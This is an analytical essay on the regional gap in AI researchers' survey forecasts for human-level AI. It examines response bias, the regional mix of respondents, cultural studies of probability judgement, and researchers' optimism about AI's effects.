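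We can learn very little about everyone invited to a survey with a 21% reply rate unless we assume something about the people who didn't reply. If 60% of respondents hold some view, they make up 0.21 × 60%, or about 13%, of everyone invited. The other 79% could all reject the view or all share it, so its true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 92%. At the 2023 reply rate of 15%, the range is 9% to 94%.

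In the invented example, the share of authors who expected HLMI early could be anywhere from 15% to 94% in Asia and from 7% to 86% in North America. An analyst couldn't tell from the replies alone which region's authors expected HLMI sooner.

These limits apply to any voluntary survey with a similar reply rate, and the true share would be at either end of the range only if people behaved very oddly. It would be 13%, for example, only if everyone who ignored the invitation rejected a view that most respondents hold. It is more informative to work out how selective the replies would have to be to produce the gap, and whether researchers are likely to behave that way.

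### What kind of selection could create the gap?

If the two regions hold the same views, selective replies create a gap only when the selection differs between them. If early researchers in the example were about 2.2 times as likely to reply as late ones in both regions, both dates would come out at about 30 years. In the table, early researchers in Asia are about 2.2 times as likely to reply as late ones, while in North America late researchers are about 2.3 times as likely to reply as early ones. If replies were selective in only one region, the ratio there would have to be about five to one to produce the same gap.

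Selection this strong, in opposite directions, is hard to believe, but weaker selection is more plausible and could still matter. If researchers in Asia who expected early dates were only 1.3 times as likely to reply as those who expected late ones, and the reverse were true in North America, two groups with identical views would appear nearly 14 years apart. Selective replies could plausibly have enlarged the 2016 gap, but they are unlikely to have produced all of it.

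The 2016 invitation also didn't reveal the survey's topic, so opinions about HLMI could have affected who replied only indirectly. Some trait would have to make people more likely to answer surveys and also be associated with early timelines in Asia but late ones in North America, and no obvious trait fits that description.

The 2023 invitation revealed more about the survey, describing its topic as the future of AI progress and linking to earlier rounds. This made it easier for optimists in one region and sceptics in the other to respond because of the topic, if they were inclined to. Yet the estimated ratio between the timelines of researchers educated in Asia and those of everyone else was about the same as in 2016. The estimates are rough, but they show no sign that revealing the topic widened the gap.

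The gap appeared again in later surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of who replied in 2016. The same imbalance among respondents would have had to recur in 2019, 2022 and 2023, when the invitations and rewards were different. Reply rates across the four surveys ranged from 15% to 21%, with AI Impacts' 2022 survey at 17%. Even so, a false gap would appear every time if sceptical North Americans and optimistic Asians were always the keenest to answer this kind of email.

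Grace and colleagues could test this within their 2023 survey. They sent at least four reminders, so they could check whether the gap was smaller among people who answered only after several. Those people are probably more like non-respondents than people who answered sooner, so a smaller gap among them would suggest that it comes from who answered. The researchers could also compare the paid and unpaid groups in their pilot, but with only about 1,000 people each, the groups are too small to compare regions. Nobody seems to have published the regional gap by reminder or by payment.

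### Who answered the question about HLMI

People who have opened the questionnaire know what it asks, so their opinions can directly affect whether they answer. Someone who finds HLMI too vague or too far off to put a date on may leave the answers blank. If such people would have given late dates, and were more common among respondents from Asia, their missing answers would make the Asian timeline look too short.

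Differences in who answered the HLMI question could explain little of the gap in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour. They collected 259 responses to the first question and 97 to the second, which together is about the same as the 352 people who took part. Most of those without an HLMI forecast had therefore never been asked for one.

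The regional forecasts use 211 of the 259 responses, because some respondents' regions were missing and, presumably, some answers were unusable. Leaving these out hardly changed the regional mix. People educated in Asia were 33% of all respondents with a known region and 32% of the 211 forecasters. For people educated in North America, the shares were 28% and 30%.

Respondents rarely skipped questions in 2023 either. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The 1,714 HLMI forecasts and 774 full-automation forecasts came from about 90% of all respondents. Some of the rest gave up early, and the analysts removed some answers that made no sense, such as probabilities that fell for later years.

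In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents (41%) didn't answer the forecasting questions, and Zhang and colleagues excluded another 14 whose answers were inconsistent or unintelligible. Only about 11% of the authors they invited gave a usable HLMI forecast. Some questionnaires left out these questions, which may explain some of the missing forecasts, but respondents could also skip any question. Zhang and colleagues compare all respondents with non-respondents by region, but don't make the same comparison between respondents who gave forecasts and those who skipped them.

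This is another reason to give the 2019 result less weight than the others. It doesn't weaken the case for a gap much, because the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2023, when few people skipped the question.

### How the regional mix moves the overall forecast

The mix of regions among respondents can't create the gap, but it does move the overall date. To see by how much, suppose that the average probabilities in Asia and North America follow exponential curves that reach 50% after 30 and 74 years. If a is the share of respondents from Asia, the pooled forecast reaches 50% in the year t for which

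a · 2^(−t/30) + (1 − a) · 2^(−t/74) = 0.5

The left side is the average probability that HLMI has still not arrived.

| Share of respondents from Asia | Pooled 50% date |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 55 years |
| 40% | about 50 years |
| 50% | about 46 years |
| 60% | about 42 years |
| 70% | about 38 years |

When the share of respondents educated in Asia rises from 30% to 50%, the pooled date moves nine years earlier, even though no individual forecast has changed. A reader who saw only the two pooled dates might conclude that researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner.

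The mix of conference authors has changed a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 had a first degree from China and 20% had one from the United States. For 2022, MacroPolo puts the Chinese share at 47%, and the website OODA Loop gives MacroPolo's American figure as about 18%. The Carnegie Endowment's study of more than 10,000 authors found that by 2025, 57% had studied in China and 13% in the United States.

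The surveys' respondents have changed more slowly. Among HLMI forecasters with a known region, the Asian share rose only from 32% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. The 2023 figure looks low, since graduates of Chinese universities alone made up 47% of NeurIPS authors in 2022, the year from which Grace and colleagues drew their sample. The lower reply rate from Asia doesn't fully account for this. If Asian-educated authors replied at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of those invited, which is still slightly below the NeurIPS figure for China alone.

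Perhaps the five other venues in the survey had fewer Asian-educated authors, or the two projects counted authors differently. Researchers from Asia may also have been harder to reach. Grace and colleagues couldn't find an email address for 8% of the authors, and 8% of the emails they sent bounced or failed, but they don't report either figure by region.

If people educated in Asia were under-represented, the overall 2023 forecast was too late, but only slightly, because the regional forecasts were much closer together by then, at an estimated 17 years for Asia and 28 for everyone else. Assuming exponential curves again, raising the Asian share from 39% to 60% would bring the overall date forward by about two years.

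The changing mix of respondents also explains little of the shift in the overall forecast from 45 years to 24. If each region's views had stayed as they were in 2016, the rise in the Asian share would have moved the overall date by less than two years. The rest of the shift most likely came from a change in what researchers expected.

Future surveys will probably draw on a population with a larger Asian majority. Analysts can keep this shift from affecting the trend by giving each region's answers a fixed share of the total weight. But weighting can't correct for unusual opinions among a region's respondents. It would also treat the growing number of Chinese researchers who stay in China as if they thought like the earlier graduates who left.

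## Do culture or education explain the gap?

If chance, averaging and selective replies explain only part of the gap, researchers educated in Asia and North America probably do expect different things from AI. Culture is an obvious possible explanation, though that suggestion came from Hans's press article, not the survey team.

"Culture" predicts nothing about dates until someone names a habit of thought that differs between regions and would change an answer about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Psychologists and technology forecasters have studied three habits that might, though nearly always with other subjects in mind:

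- People in some countries may state probabilities with more confidence than people elsewhere.
- They may expect different patterns of change, for example in whether a trend will continue.
- Experts in some countries may give earlier dates for new technology of every kind.

### Do people in different countries use probabilities differently?

In the 1960s, the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed that Asian students in the United States seemed to judge probabilities differently from other students. He and George Wright later found that people from several Asian groups were more overconfident than British people. In this research, someone who feels 80% sure of each of 100 answers but gets only 65 right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

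*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) compared 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, with 44 students at the University of Michigan. Both groups answered the same 29 general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was right. In Japan, 92 students at Hokkaido University did the same with a longer set of questions.

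| Median result | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 13.4 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Extra confidence when right, in percentage points | 11.7 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Overall error score | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

The error score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The three countries' scores didn't differ significantly. The Chinese students overstated their confidence more than the others, but they were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

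The Japanese students resembled the Americans on every measure, and Yates and colleagues concluded that a simple cultural explanation "might be untenable". They suggested that people may learn whichever skill their society rewards. Lechuga and Wiebe (2011), in *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, say that researchers have seldom tried to explain such differences between cultures. A habit found in China but not in Japan can't be a general Asian one, and it wouldn't explain why Indian and other Asian respondents to the 2016 AI survey gave dates nearly as early as the Chinese did.

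A more basic problem is that overconfidence doesn't obviously make dates earlier. In another experiment, Yates and colleagues asked 60 students in Beijing and 54 in Michigan for ranges that should contain the true value of a quantity 98% of the time. For future quantities, such as the temperature a few days later, the true value fell outside the Chinese students' ranges 53% of the time and outside the Americans' 41% of the time. A researcher who gives ranges that are too narrow would put the 10% and 90% dates for HLMI too close together, but the 50% date needn't change.

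When the question names the years and asks for probabilities, overconfidence pushes the answers away from 50%. The median answers to this version in 2016 were all well below 50%, so more confidence would have lowered them further. Lower probabilities imply later dates, so this effect would not explain the earlier dates from researchers educated in Asia.

Confidence can still affect the date when a group's average probability passes 50%. If 60% of a group were certain that HLMI would arrive in year 20 and the rest were certain of year 150, the average would pass 50% in year 20. With the more gradual curves used for the "early" and "late" researchers above, it did so in year 37. But the 2016 regression, which used each person's own 50% date instead of a group average, also found the gap.

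If regional habits in using probabilities contribute to the gap, it should be wider among respondents asked for probabilities than among those asked for dates. Anyone with the survey answers and the respondents' regions could check this. For now, the evidence comes from students answering quiz questions. Yates and colleagues called for studies of experts and cited earlier work in which meteorologists and accountants were only slightly overconfident.

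### Do they expect different patterns of change?

Ji, Nisbett and Su, in *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (2001), argue that Chinese traditions treat the world as constantly changing, often from one extreme to its opposite, while Western traditions emphasise stability or movement in a straight line. They tested the idea on students in Beijing and Michigan.

In the first study, 63 Chinese and 56 American students judged how likely four changes were: a couple would break up after graduating, two children fighting at kindergarten would one day fall in love, a student from a poor family would become rich, and a chess champion would lose the next game. The Chinese students gave higher probabilities for all four, averaging about 56%, compared with 36% for the Americans.

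HLMI would be a huge change, so researchers with the same habit might give it a higher probability by any given year. The gap between these two sets of students, about 20 points, also matches the earlier illustration with two kinds of researcher, in which the Asian group gave HLMI a 50% chance by year 30 and the North American group gave it 30%. However, all four questions asked for the chance that something would change, so the Chinese students may simply have preferred higher numbers, whatever the question.

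The next two studies avoid this problem and suggest the opposite. In both, students looked at 12 graphs of trends, such as world economic growth or deaths from cancer, with three points on each. In the first study, 63 Chinese and 48 American students gave the probabilities, adding up to 100%, that each trend would go up, go down or stay level. On every graph, the Americans gave a higher probability than the Chinese that the trend would continue. In the second, 58 Chinese and 75 American students marked the next two points on each graph. The Americans mostly extended the line, while the Chinese more often bent it or reversed its direction. In both studies, the difference was larger when the trend was accelerating.

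In 2016, 67% of the AI researchers surveyed said that progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first. A researcher who expects an accelerating trend like this to slow down or reverse should give a later date for HLMI than one who expects it to continue.

Ji and colleagues' results therefore predict that Chinese researchers will give early dates if they see HLMI as a break with the present, and late dates if they see it as the endpoint of an existing trend. Because the results could explain a gap in either direction, they are weak evidence that culture explains the actual gap.

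The AI surveys include a question that could help test whether researchers educated in China distrust trends. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own research areas had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in them. In 2023, extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years when the team asked about HLMI directly. If researchers educated in China do distrust trends, their direct forecasts should be later than their extrapolated ones by a wider margin than among North Americans.

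Findings about students in 2001 may also be a poor guide to researchers who have lived in several countries. *Culture, Change, and Prediction* describes how two national groups think, but one person can think in both ways. In experiments described in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Chinese students explained events more by outside circumstances after seeing Chinese images, and more by causes within the person after seeing American images. If images alone can change how people explain events, years in a Canadian laboratory might have a larger effect.

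### Do experts in some countries give earlier dates for everything?

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers the same questions at least twice and sees the group's answers in between, so they can revise their own. Japan's government has used the method since 1971 to forecast technology. In the early 1990s, a German institute translated the latest Japanese questionnaire and gave it to experts in Germany. Breiner, Cuhls and Grupp (1994) explain that the project was partly meant to reveal "cultural influences on technology assessment".

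*Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) found few cultural or educational influences on dates. It compared the final answers of 2,385 Japanese and 857 German experts on 1,146 topics, from materials to medicine. The average date was 2006 in both countries, and for 62% of topics the two national dates were less than three years apart. The Japanese gave earlier dates for information technology and transport, and the Germans for materials, communications and space. The German experts didn't know the Japanese results when they answered, so they weren't copying them.

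However, the comparison can't show disagreement about the distant future. The questionnaire ended at 2020, about 30 years ahead, and the analysts counted every answer of "not by 2020" as 2021 to 2025. If the Japanese had expected some invention in 2030 and the Germans in 2090, both answers would have been recorded as 2021 to 2025. The 44-year gap in AI timelines runs from year 30 to year 74, entirely after the period the questionnaire covered.

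*Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, reports a smaller follow-up survey of 405 Japanese and 459 German experts, which included 14 topics on AI. Experts from both countries wrote the questions together, which reduced translation problems. For AI with abilities close to those of people, such as recognising photographs as quickly as a person does, the Japanese tended to give later dates than the Germans. If Asian experts were generally more optimistic about AI dates, the Japanese would have given earlier ones.

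Satoh and colleagues suggest that Japanese researchers had worked so much on recognising handwritten characters that they knew how hard the problem was. German experts gave a date five years later than the Japanese for understanding how animals' brains process information, and the team thinks this is probably because they expected animal protection law to slow the experiments. These explanations are guesses, but they concern research experience and law rather than national attitudes to the future.

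The Delphi surveys compared Japan with Germany, not China with the United States, and few of the Asian respondents in 2016 had studied in Japan. The surveys are therefore evidence against a forecasting habit shared across Asia, but they don't rule out one specific to China or India.

The 2016 survey allows a similar check among AI researchers, because Grace and colleagues also published the dates that respondents educated in Europe gave for the automation of jobs.

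| Years until the aggregate forecast reaches 50% | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation of labour | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian dates come before North American ones in every row, which is some support for a general habit of forecasting early. But such a habit should also have affected the forecasts for truck drivers, where the two regions are less than five months apart. The order of the regions also varies. Europeans are in the middle for HLMI, but they gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons, and their date for the automation of AI research is 29 years earlier than the Asian one. Each figure probably comes from only about 30 people, so some of these differences are likely to be noise.

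A contrast between Eastern and Western thought would not explain the difference in HLMI dates between Europe and North America. Psychologists do find differences within the West. Yates and colleagues cite a study in which 93% of American drivers and 69% of Swedish ones considered themselves more skilful than the median driver in the room. That result gives no reason to expect Americans to be more cautious than Europeans in their AI forecasts.

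### Do Americans in general expect human-level AI late?

The American public gave much earlier dates than American researchers did. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 people in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers in the same way as the 2016 researcher survey, the public's average reached 50% in 2026, compared with about 2092 for researchers educated in the United States. The public answered the fixed-years version of the question, which tends to produce later dates.

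The public's definition was easier to meet, since machines had to outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, not every worker at every task. GovAI doubts that this explains the difference, partly because a 2017 pilot survey gave similar results with what GovAI calls the researchers' definition. But the pilot wording it quotes describes a system with the intelligence of an average human, which is also much easier to achieve than HLMI. The 2019 survey of researchers is better evidence against this explanation, because Zhang and colleagues used a definition close to the public's and their respondents still gave 2060 as the overall 50% date.

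A general American reluctance to expect HLMI soon therefore probably doesn't explain the late North American dates. If nationality has an effect, it must affect researchers but not the American public. Technical education alone doesn't seem to produce such an effect. The 195 members of the public with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median 50% chance of HLMI by 2028, almost the same as everyone else, though they gave a lower chance than others by 2068, at 73%.

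The poll doesn't rule out a cultural difference between Americans and Asians, because people in Asia might have given even earlier dates to the same question. The closest available comparison gives no sign that they would have. Students at two leading Chinese universities were less likely than American adults to think that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, though the two polls used different answer scales.

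### Could schooling or the workplace be responsible?

Researchers may learn their expectations from their teachers or colleagues instead of from the wider culture. The Chinese paper *过度自信的跨文化差异* ("Cross-cultural differences in overconfidence") describes the argument that Chinese schooling encourages students to memorise and inherit traditions, while American schooling encourages them to criticise and argue. According to this argument, Americans therefore think of more evidence against their first judgement. A student trained to look for objections might also think of more ways for HLMI to be delayed, but this is conjecture, since the argument concerns confidence in general.

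Lessons about the past could have a similar effect. Earlier AI researchers made promises they couldn't keep, and North American courses may spend more time on these disappointments than Asian ones do, though this too is conjecture. If memories of the disappointments strongly affected forecasts, researchers who had lived through them should give later dates than their younger colleagues, but seniority had no detectable effect in 2016 or 2023. This is a weak test, because the median respondent in 2016 was only six years into their career and had probably never seen the field in decline.

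For the workplace, there is enough information for a rough calculation. Suppose that only the place of work affects timelines, and that Asian-educated researchers who have left Asia give the same dates as their North American colleagues. In 2019, at most about a third of Asian-educated respondents worked in Asia, so that third would have to produce the whole difference between the groups. The regressions compare averages of logarithms, so the ratio for this third would have to be roughly the cube of the ratio for the whole group:

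- In 2019, North American timelines were 1.6 times as long as Asian ones. Researchers working in North America would have to give dates about four times as far away as those working in Asia (1.6³ ≈ 4).
- In 2016, the ratio was 2.9. If the same share worked in Asia then, the required ratio would be about 24, and researchers in Asia would have to expect HLMI in about 3 years when North Americans expected it in 74.

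A ratio of four is large but conceivable, while a ratio of 24 is not conceivable. Where researchers work could contribute to the gap, but it probably can't explain all of it. The kind of workplace doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since the Asian coefficient in 2019 hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the kind of workplace.

### What would separate upbringing from workplace?

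Migrants are the people to ask, because they grew up in one region and work in another. If a survey recorded both places, the two explanations would predict different answers from them:

| Studied in | Works in | Timeline if upbringing or schooling matters | Timeline if workplace matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Asia | Earlier | Earlier |
| Asia | North America | Earlier | Later |
| North America | Asia | Later | Earlier |
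| North America | North America | Later | Later |

The second row is the easiest to study. The 2023 survey has forecasts from 624 people educated in Asia, and someone would have to look up where they worked. If 40% were in Asia, and individual answers varied about as much as in 2016, a difference of a factor of about 1.2 between the timelines of those who stayed and those who left would be statistically significant. The third row would be much harder to fill, since few researchers educated in North America move to Asia.

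Surveys would also need to ask where respondents grew up, because someone who went to school in Seoul and university in Boston now counts as North American. If these researchers gave timelines similar to those of researchers who stayed in Asia until their doctorate, upbringing would be a more likely cause of the gap than university. If their timelines were closer to those of classmates who grew up in Boston, university or later experience would be the more likely cause.

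Even a complete table couldn't show whether culture or education explains the gap, because the people who left Asia may already have expected more from AI than those who stayed. To check, researchers would have to ask students in Beijing or Delhi for their timelines before they apply for doctorates, and ask them all again several years later, whether or not they moved abroad.

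## Are researchers educated in Asia more optimistic about AI, and does that explain the gap?

In surveys, researchers educated in Asia are slightly more hopeful than those educated in North America about what AI will do, but the one direct test found no sign that this hope leads them to give earlier dates for human-level AI. "Optimistic" can mean expecting AI to do good or expecting it to arrive soon, and a researcher can hold one view without the other. For example, someone can expect human-level AI within 20 years and dread it.

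### Do they expect better consequences?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the median probability for each effect by the region where respondents did their undergraduate degree.

| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
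|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues summarised answers to the same question with a probability-weighted score from −2 for "extremely bad" to +2 for "extremely good", with 0 for neutral and 1 for "on balance good". Scoring the medians above in the same way gives about 0.4 for researchers educated in Asia and 0.2 for those educated in North America. Both groups typically expected more good than harm, but those educated in Asia were more hopeful by about a fifth of the distance from neutral to "on balance good". The medians for industry and academia give 0.3 and 0.2.

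### Why do they also give a higher chance of extinction?

Grace and colleagues also asked directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% among people educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. So the group educated in Asia was more hopeful about AI's effects but also gave a higher probability of catastrophe.

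Expecting HLMI sooner explains little of this difference. One version of the question asked about extinction within the next 100 years, which HLMI could hardly cause if it arrived later, but most respondents everywhere expected it well before then. If we assume exponential curves and use the 2023 estimates of 17 years until HLMI for Asia and 28 for everyone else, the chance of HLMI within a century is about 98% in Asia and 92% elsewhere. If both groups thought HLMI equally dangerous once it existed, an answer of 5% elsewhere would correspond to about 5.4% in Asia, not 10%. People who expect HLMI soon may also think there is less time to make it safe, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

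A habit of giving higher probabilities might explain more. It could raise a single answer about extinction, but not all five answers when they must add up to 100%. That would fit the results, because the two regions gave the same median for "extremely bad" when it was one of five options. The same habit could make HLMI look closer when people are asked for its probability by a given year. This is conjecture, and the difference between 5% and 10% is small compared with the spread of individual answers. On the most widely asked version of the extinction question, the middle half of all respondents' answers spanned 19 percentage points.

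Many AI researchers expect both great benefits and serious dangers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In ESPAI, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI's extinction questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. When they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misuse. But it suggests that the regional medians are a poor measure of how much researchers worry about extinction from day to day.

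### What do international polls add?

The regional difference is clearer in polls of the general public. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a 30-country poll that the research company Ipsos ran in spring 2025. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

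The difference had already appeared in a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites. In that survey, 47% of people in North America were concerned about harm from AI, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia.

Asian opinion varies between countries and changes over time, though. India supplied more of the 2016 ESPAI respondents than any other Asian country except China. The share of people in India who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country in the poll, and the share who were excited rose by only two points.

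Researchers often don't share the attitudes of the public around them, so these polls may not help explain the gap in timelines. Stanford HAI reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 73% of AI experts living in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults in general. The experts were also more positive about AI's effects on the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%).

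O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar divide when they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll. The researchers worked in 92 countries, but those in the UK didn't differ substantially from the rest on any major issue. In the UK, at least, AI researchers' views were closer to those of their foreign colleagues than to those of the public. The published results don't compare Asia with North America, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

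*Conditional Values* (2026) analyses answers from 24 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. General optimism about science and technology best predicted whether a person thought AI was good for humanity, and the study warns against inferring openness to AI directly from national averages. People who choose a career in AI research probably have that optimism wherever they grew up, which may be one reason why researchers from different regions differ less in their views of AI than the publics of those regions do.

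International polls also classify people by where they live. Most of the Asian-educated researchers in the 2019 survey worked outside Asia, so a poll of people in Beijing or Jakarta doesn't directly measure the environment those researchers were in.

Hopes and fears about AI also don't reliably predict the dates people give, since a public can be less hopeful than experts and still expect human-level AI sooner. Stanford HAI reports that the American public's forecasts about specific AI capabilities matched those of experts in only 9% of cases, and that where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. Yet in 2018 the American public gave much earlier dates for HLMI than researchers did.

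### Does expecting good consequences explain early dates?

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave each respondent to their 2019 survey a score on the scale from −2 to +2 and added it to their full regression model of timelines. If researchers educated in Asia gave early dates because they expected AI to do good, a higher score should have predicted earlier dates, and adding the score should have moved the Asia coefficient towards zero.

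| Term | Demographic model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Educated in Asia (standard error) | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) |
| Expected impact of HLMI (standard error) | not included | −0.028 (0.123) |

The coefficient for expected impact is close to zero. If the score entered the model on its original scale, each step towards a better outcome was associated with timelines about 3% shorter, with a 95% range from 24% shorter to 24% longer. Adding the score moved the Asia coefficient slightly away from zero.

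The full model also added citations, type of workplace and several other variables. The stability of the Asia coefficient is therefore not proof in itself, because one variable could have reduced it while another increased it. A separate calculation makes this less of a worry. Expected impact can explain only as much of the gap as

(difference in score between regions) × (effect of one step on log timelines)

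Based on the 2023 medians, optimism differs between the regions by about 0.2 steps. Multiplying that by −0.27, the strongest effect per step in the 95% range, gives about −0.05, or a ninth of the original Asia coefficient of −0.472. For optimism to account for the whole coefficient, each step would have to divide timelines by more than ten. The regional difference may have been larger among the 2019 respondents, but even half a step, with the same effect, would explain less than a third of the gap.

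The test is weaker evidence about other attitudes that people might call optimism. The score measures whether someone expects more good than harm, not how much they think AI will matter. A person who gives "extremely good" and "extremely bad" 50% each scores 0, the same as someone certain that the effect will be neutral. Researchers educated in Asia might expect AI to have larger effects, good or bad, and this could affect their dates without affecting their scores. Their 2023 answers leave that possibility open, since they gave higher probabilities both to an extremely good outcome and, when asked directly, to extinction.

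The score also doesn't capture confidence in current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The figure isn't broken down by region. If researchers educated in Asia are less sceptical of current methods than those educated in North America, that would explain their early dates more naturally than a belief that AI will benefit humanity.

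The 2019 result also comes from only 289 forecasts, made under the easier definition of HLMI. The 2023 survey would allow a much stronger test, though nobody seems to have published one. Of its 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the question about consequences, so at least 1,640 must have answered both that question and the one about HLMI dates.

### Do they expect everything to happen sooner?

Saying that researchers educated in Asia give earlier dates for HLMI because they expect it sooner only repeats the finding. Optimism about speed could explain the gap if they expect faster AI progress in general. In that case, they should also give earlier dates for other achievements, by a roughly similar proportion.

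The 2016 forecasts for jobs allow a rough check. The last column of the table below shows the date North Americans would have given if their forecasts had differed from Asians' by the same ratio as for HLMI (74 years to 30).

| Years until the aggregate forecast reaches 50% | Asia | North America | Ratio | North America if the ratio matched HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.04 | 25 |
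| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 2.02 | 25 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 1.31 | 77 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 1.13 | 269 |
| Full automation of labour | 104.2 | 168.6 | 1.62 | 257 |

None of the North American dates is as late as the last column predicts. The five ratios average about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for HLMI. (This is a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios.)

The differences between rows may be due to chance. About 30 people from each region answered these questions, and if their answers varied as much as the HLMI forecasts did, chance could easily raise or lower any of the ratios by a factor of 1.8. A general tendency to give dates 1.4 times as far away would be consistent with all five rows and would account for a little over a third of the HLMI gap on a logarithmic scale. General optimism about the speed of AI progress could therefore explain part of the gap,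 but it wouldn't explain the rest, or why Europeans gave an earlier date for AI researchers than Asians did.

More surprisingly, the Asian group's date for HLMI was 30 years away, while its date for automating AI researchers was 109 years away, even though HLMI covers every task, including AI research. That 79-year gap is much larger than the 44-year gap between the two regions' HLMI dates. North American dates had the same inconsistency, but the gap was smaller, at about 50 years. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, and with so few respondents the regional difference could be partly chance. But researchers educated in Asia may have given early dates for the HLMI question in particular, perhaps because they read "every task" less strictly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

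Individual answers give better evidence against a general optimism about speed. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent to forecast HLMI and three specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. If some people expect faster progress in general, those who gave early dates for HLMI should also have given early dates for the milestones. The team found no statistically significant correlation, with p-values of 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the analysis. With only about 37 forecasts per milestone, the analysis could have missed a weak link. Most of the milestones were also nearer than HLMI, and someone may expect rapid progress this decade but a long wait for the last few abilities.

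Researchers' overall date for HLMI moved earlier between 2016 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues report that three of the four job forecasts (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Part of the shift to later dates was unavoidable for the nearest goals, because people don't give a past date for something they think hasn't happened. Still, researchers can evidently expect HLMI sooner without expecting everything else sooner.

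### What can the forecasts now falling due show?

Three of the job dates in the 2016 survey fall around 2026. Counted from May and June 2016, when people answered, the Asian dates for retail salespeople and truck drivers passed in the middle of 2026, and the North American date for truck drivers falls around the end of the year.

It is hard to tell whether the forecast events have happened, because the survey asks whether automating the whole occupation is feasible, and a job could qualify even if nobody has automated it. Aurora, an American company, announced in May 2025 that it had begun driverless freight deliveries between Dallas and Houston. A service on one route shows that machines can do part of a truck driver's work, but not that they can do all of it. In shops, self-service tills take payment but don't advise customers or deal with complaints. In their milestone questions, Zhang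 and colleagues asked when something would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence of which group had judged better. For truck drivers, the two dates are less than five months apart, so no outcome could show which group was more accurate. Retail is a more promising test, because the North American date is twice as far away as the Asian one. But even a forecaster whose 50% dates are perfectly calibrated will see half of them pass without the event.

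The evidence would be weak. If both regions' forecasts for retail salespeople follow exponential curves, a rough calculation puts the chance of full automation by December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey, at about 52% on the Asian curve and 30% on the North American one.

| Could machines do the whole retail job by December 2026? | Probability on the Asian curve | Probability on the North American curve | Which forecast does better? |
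|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52% | 30% | Asian, by a factor of 1.7 |
| No | 48% | 70% | North American, by a factor of 1.4 |

Someone with no initial view about which group forecasts better would become only 63% confident in the researchers educated in Asia if the answer were yes, or 59% confident in those educated in North America if it were no. Adding truck drivers would barely change either figure.

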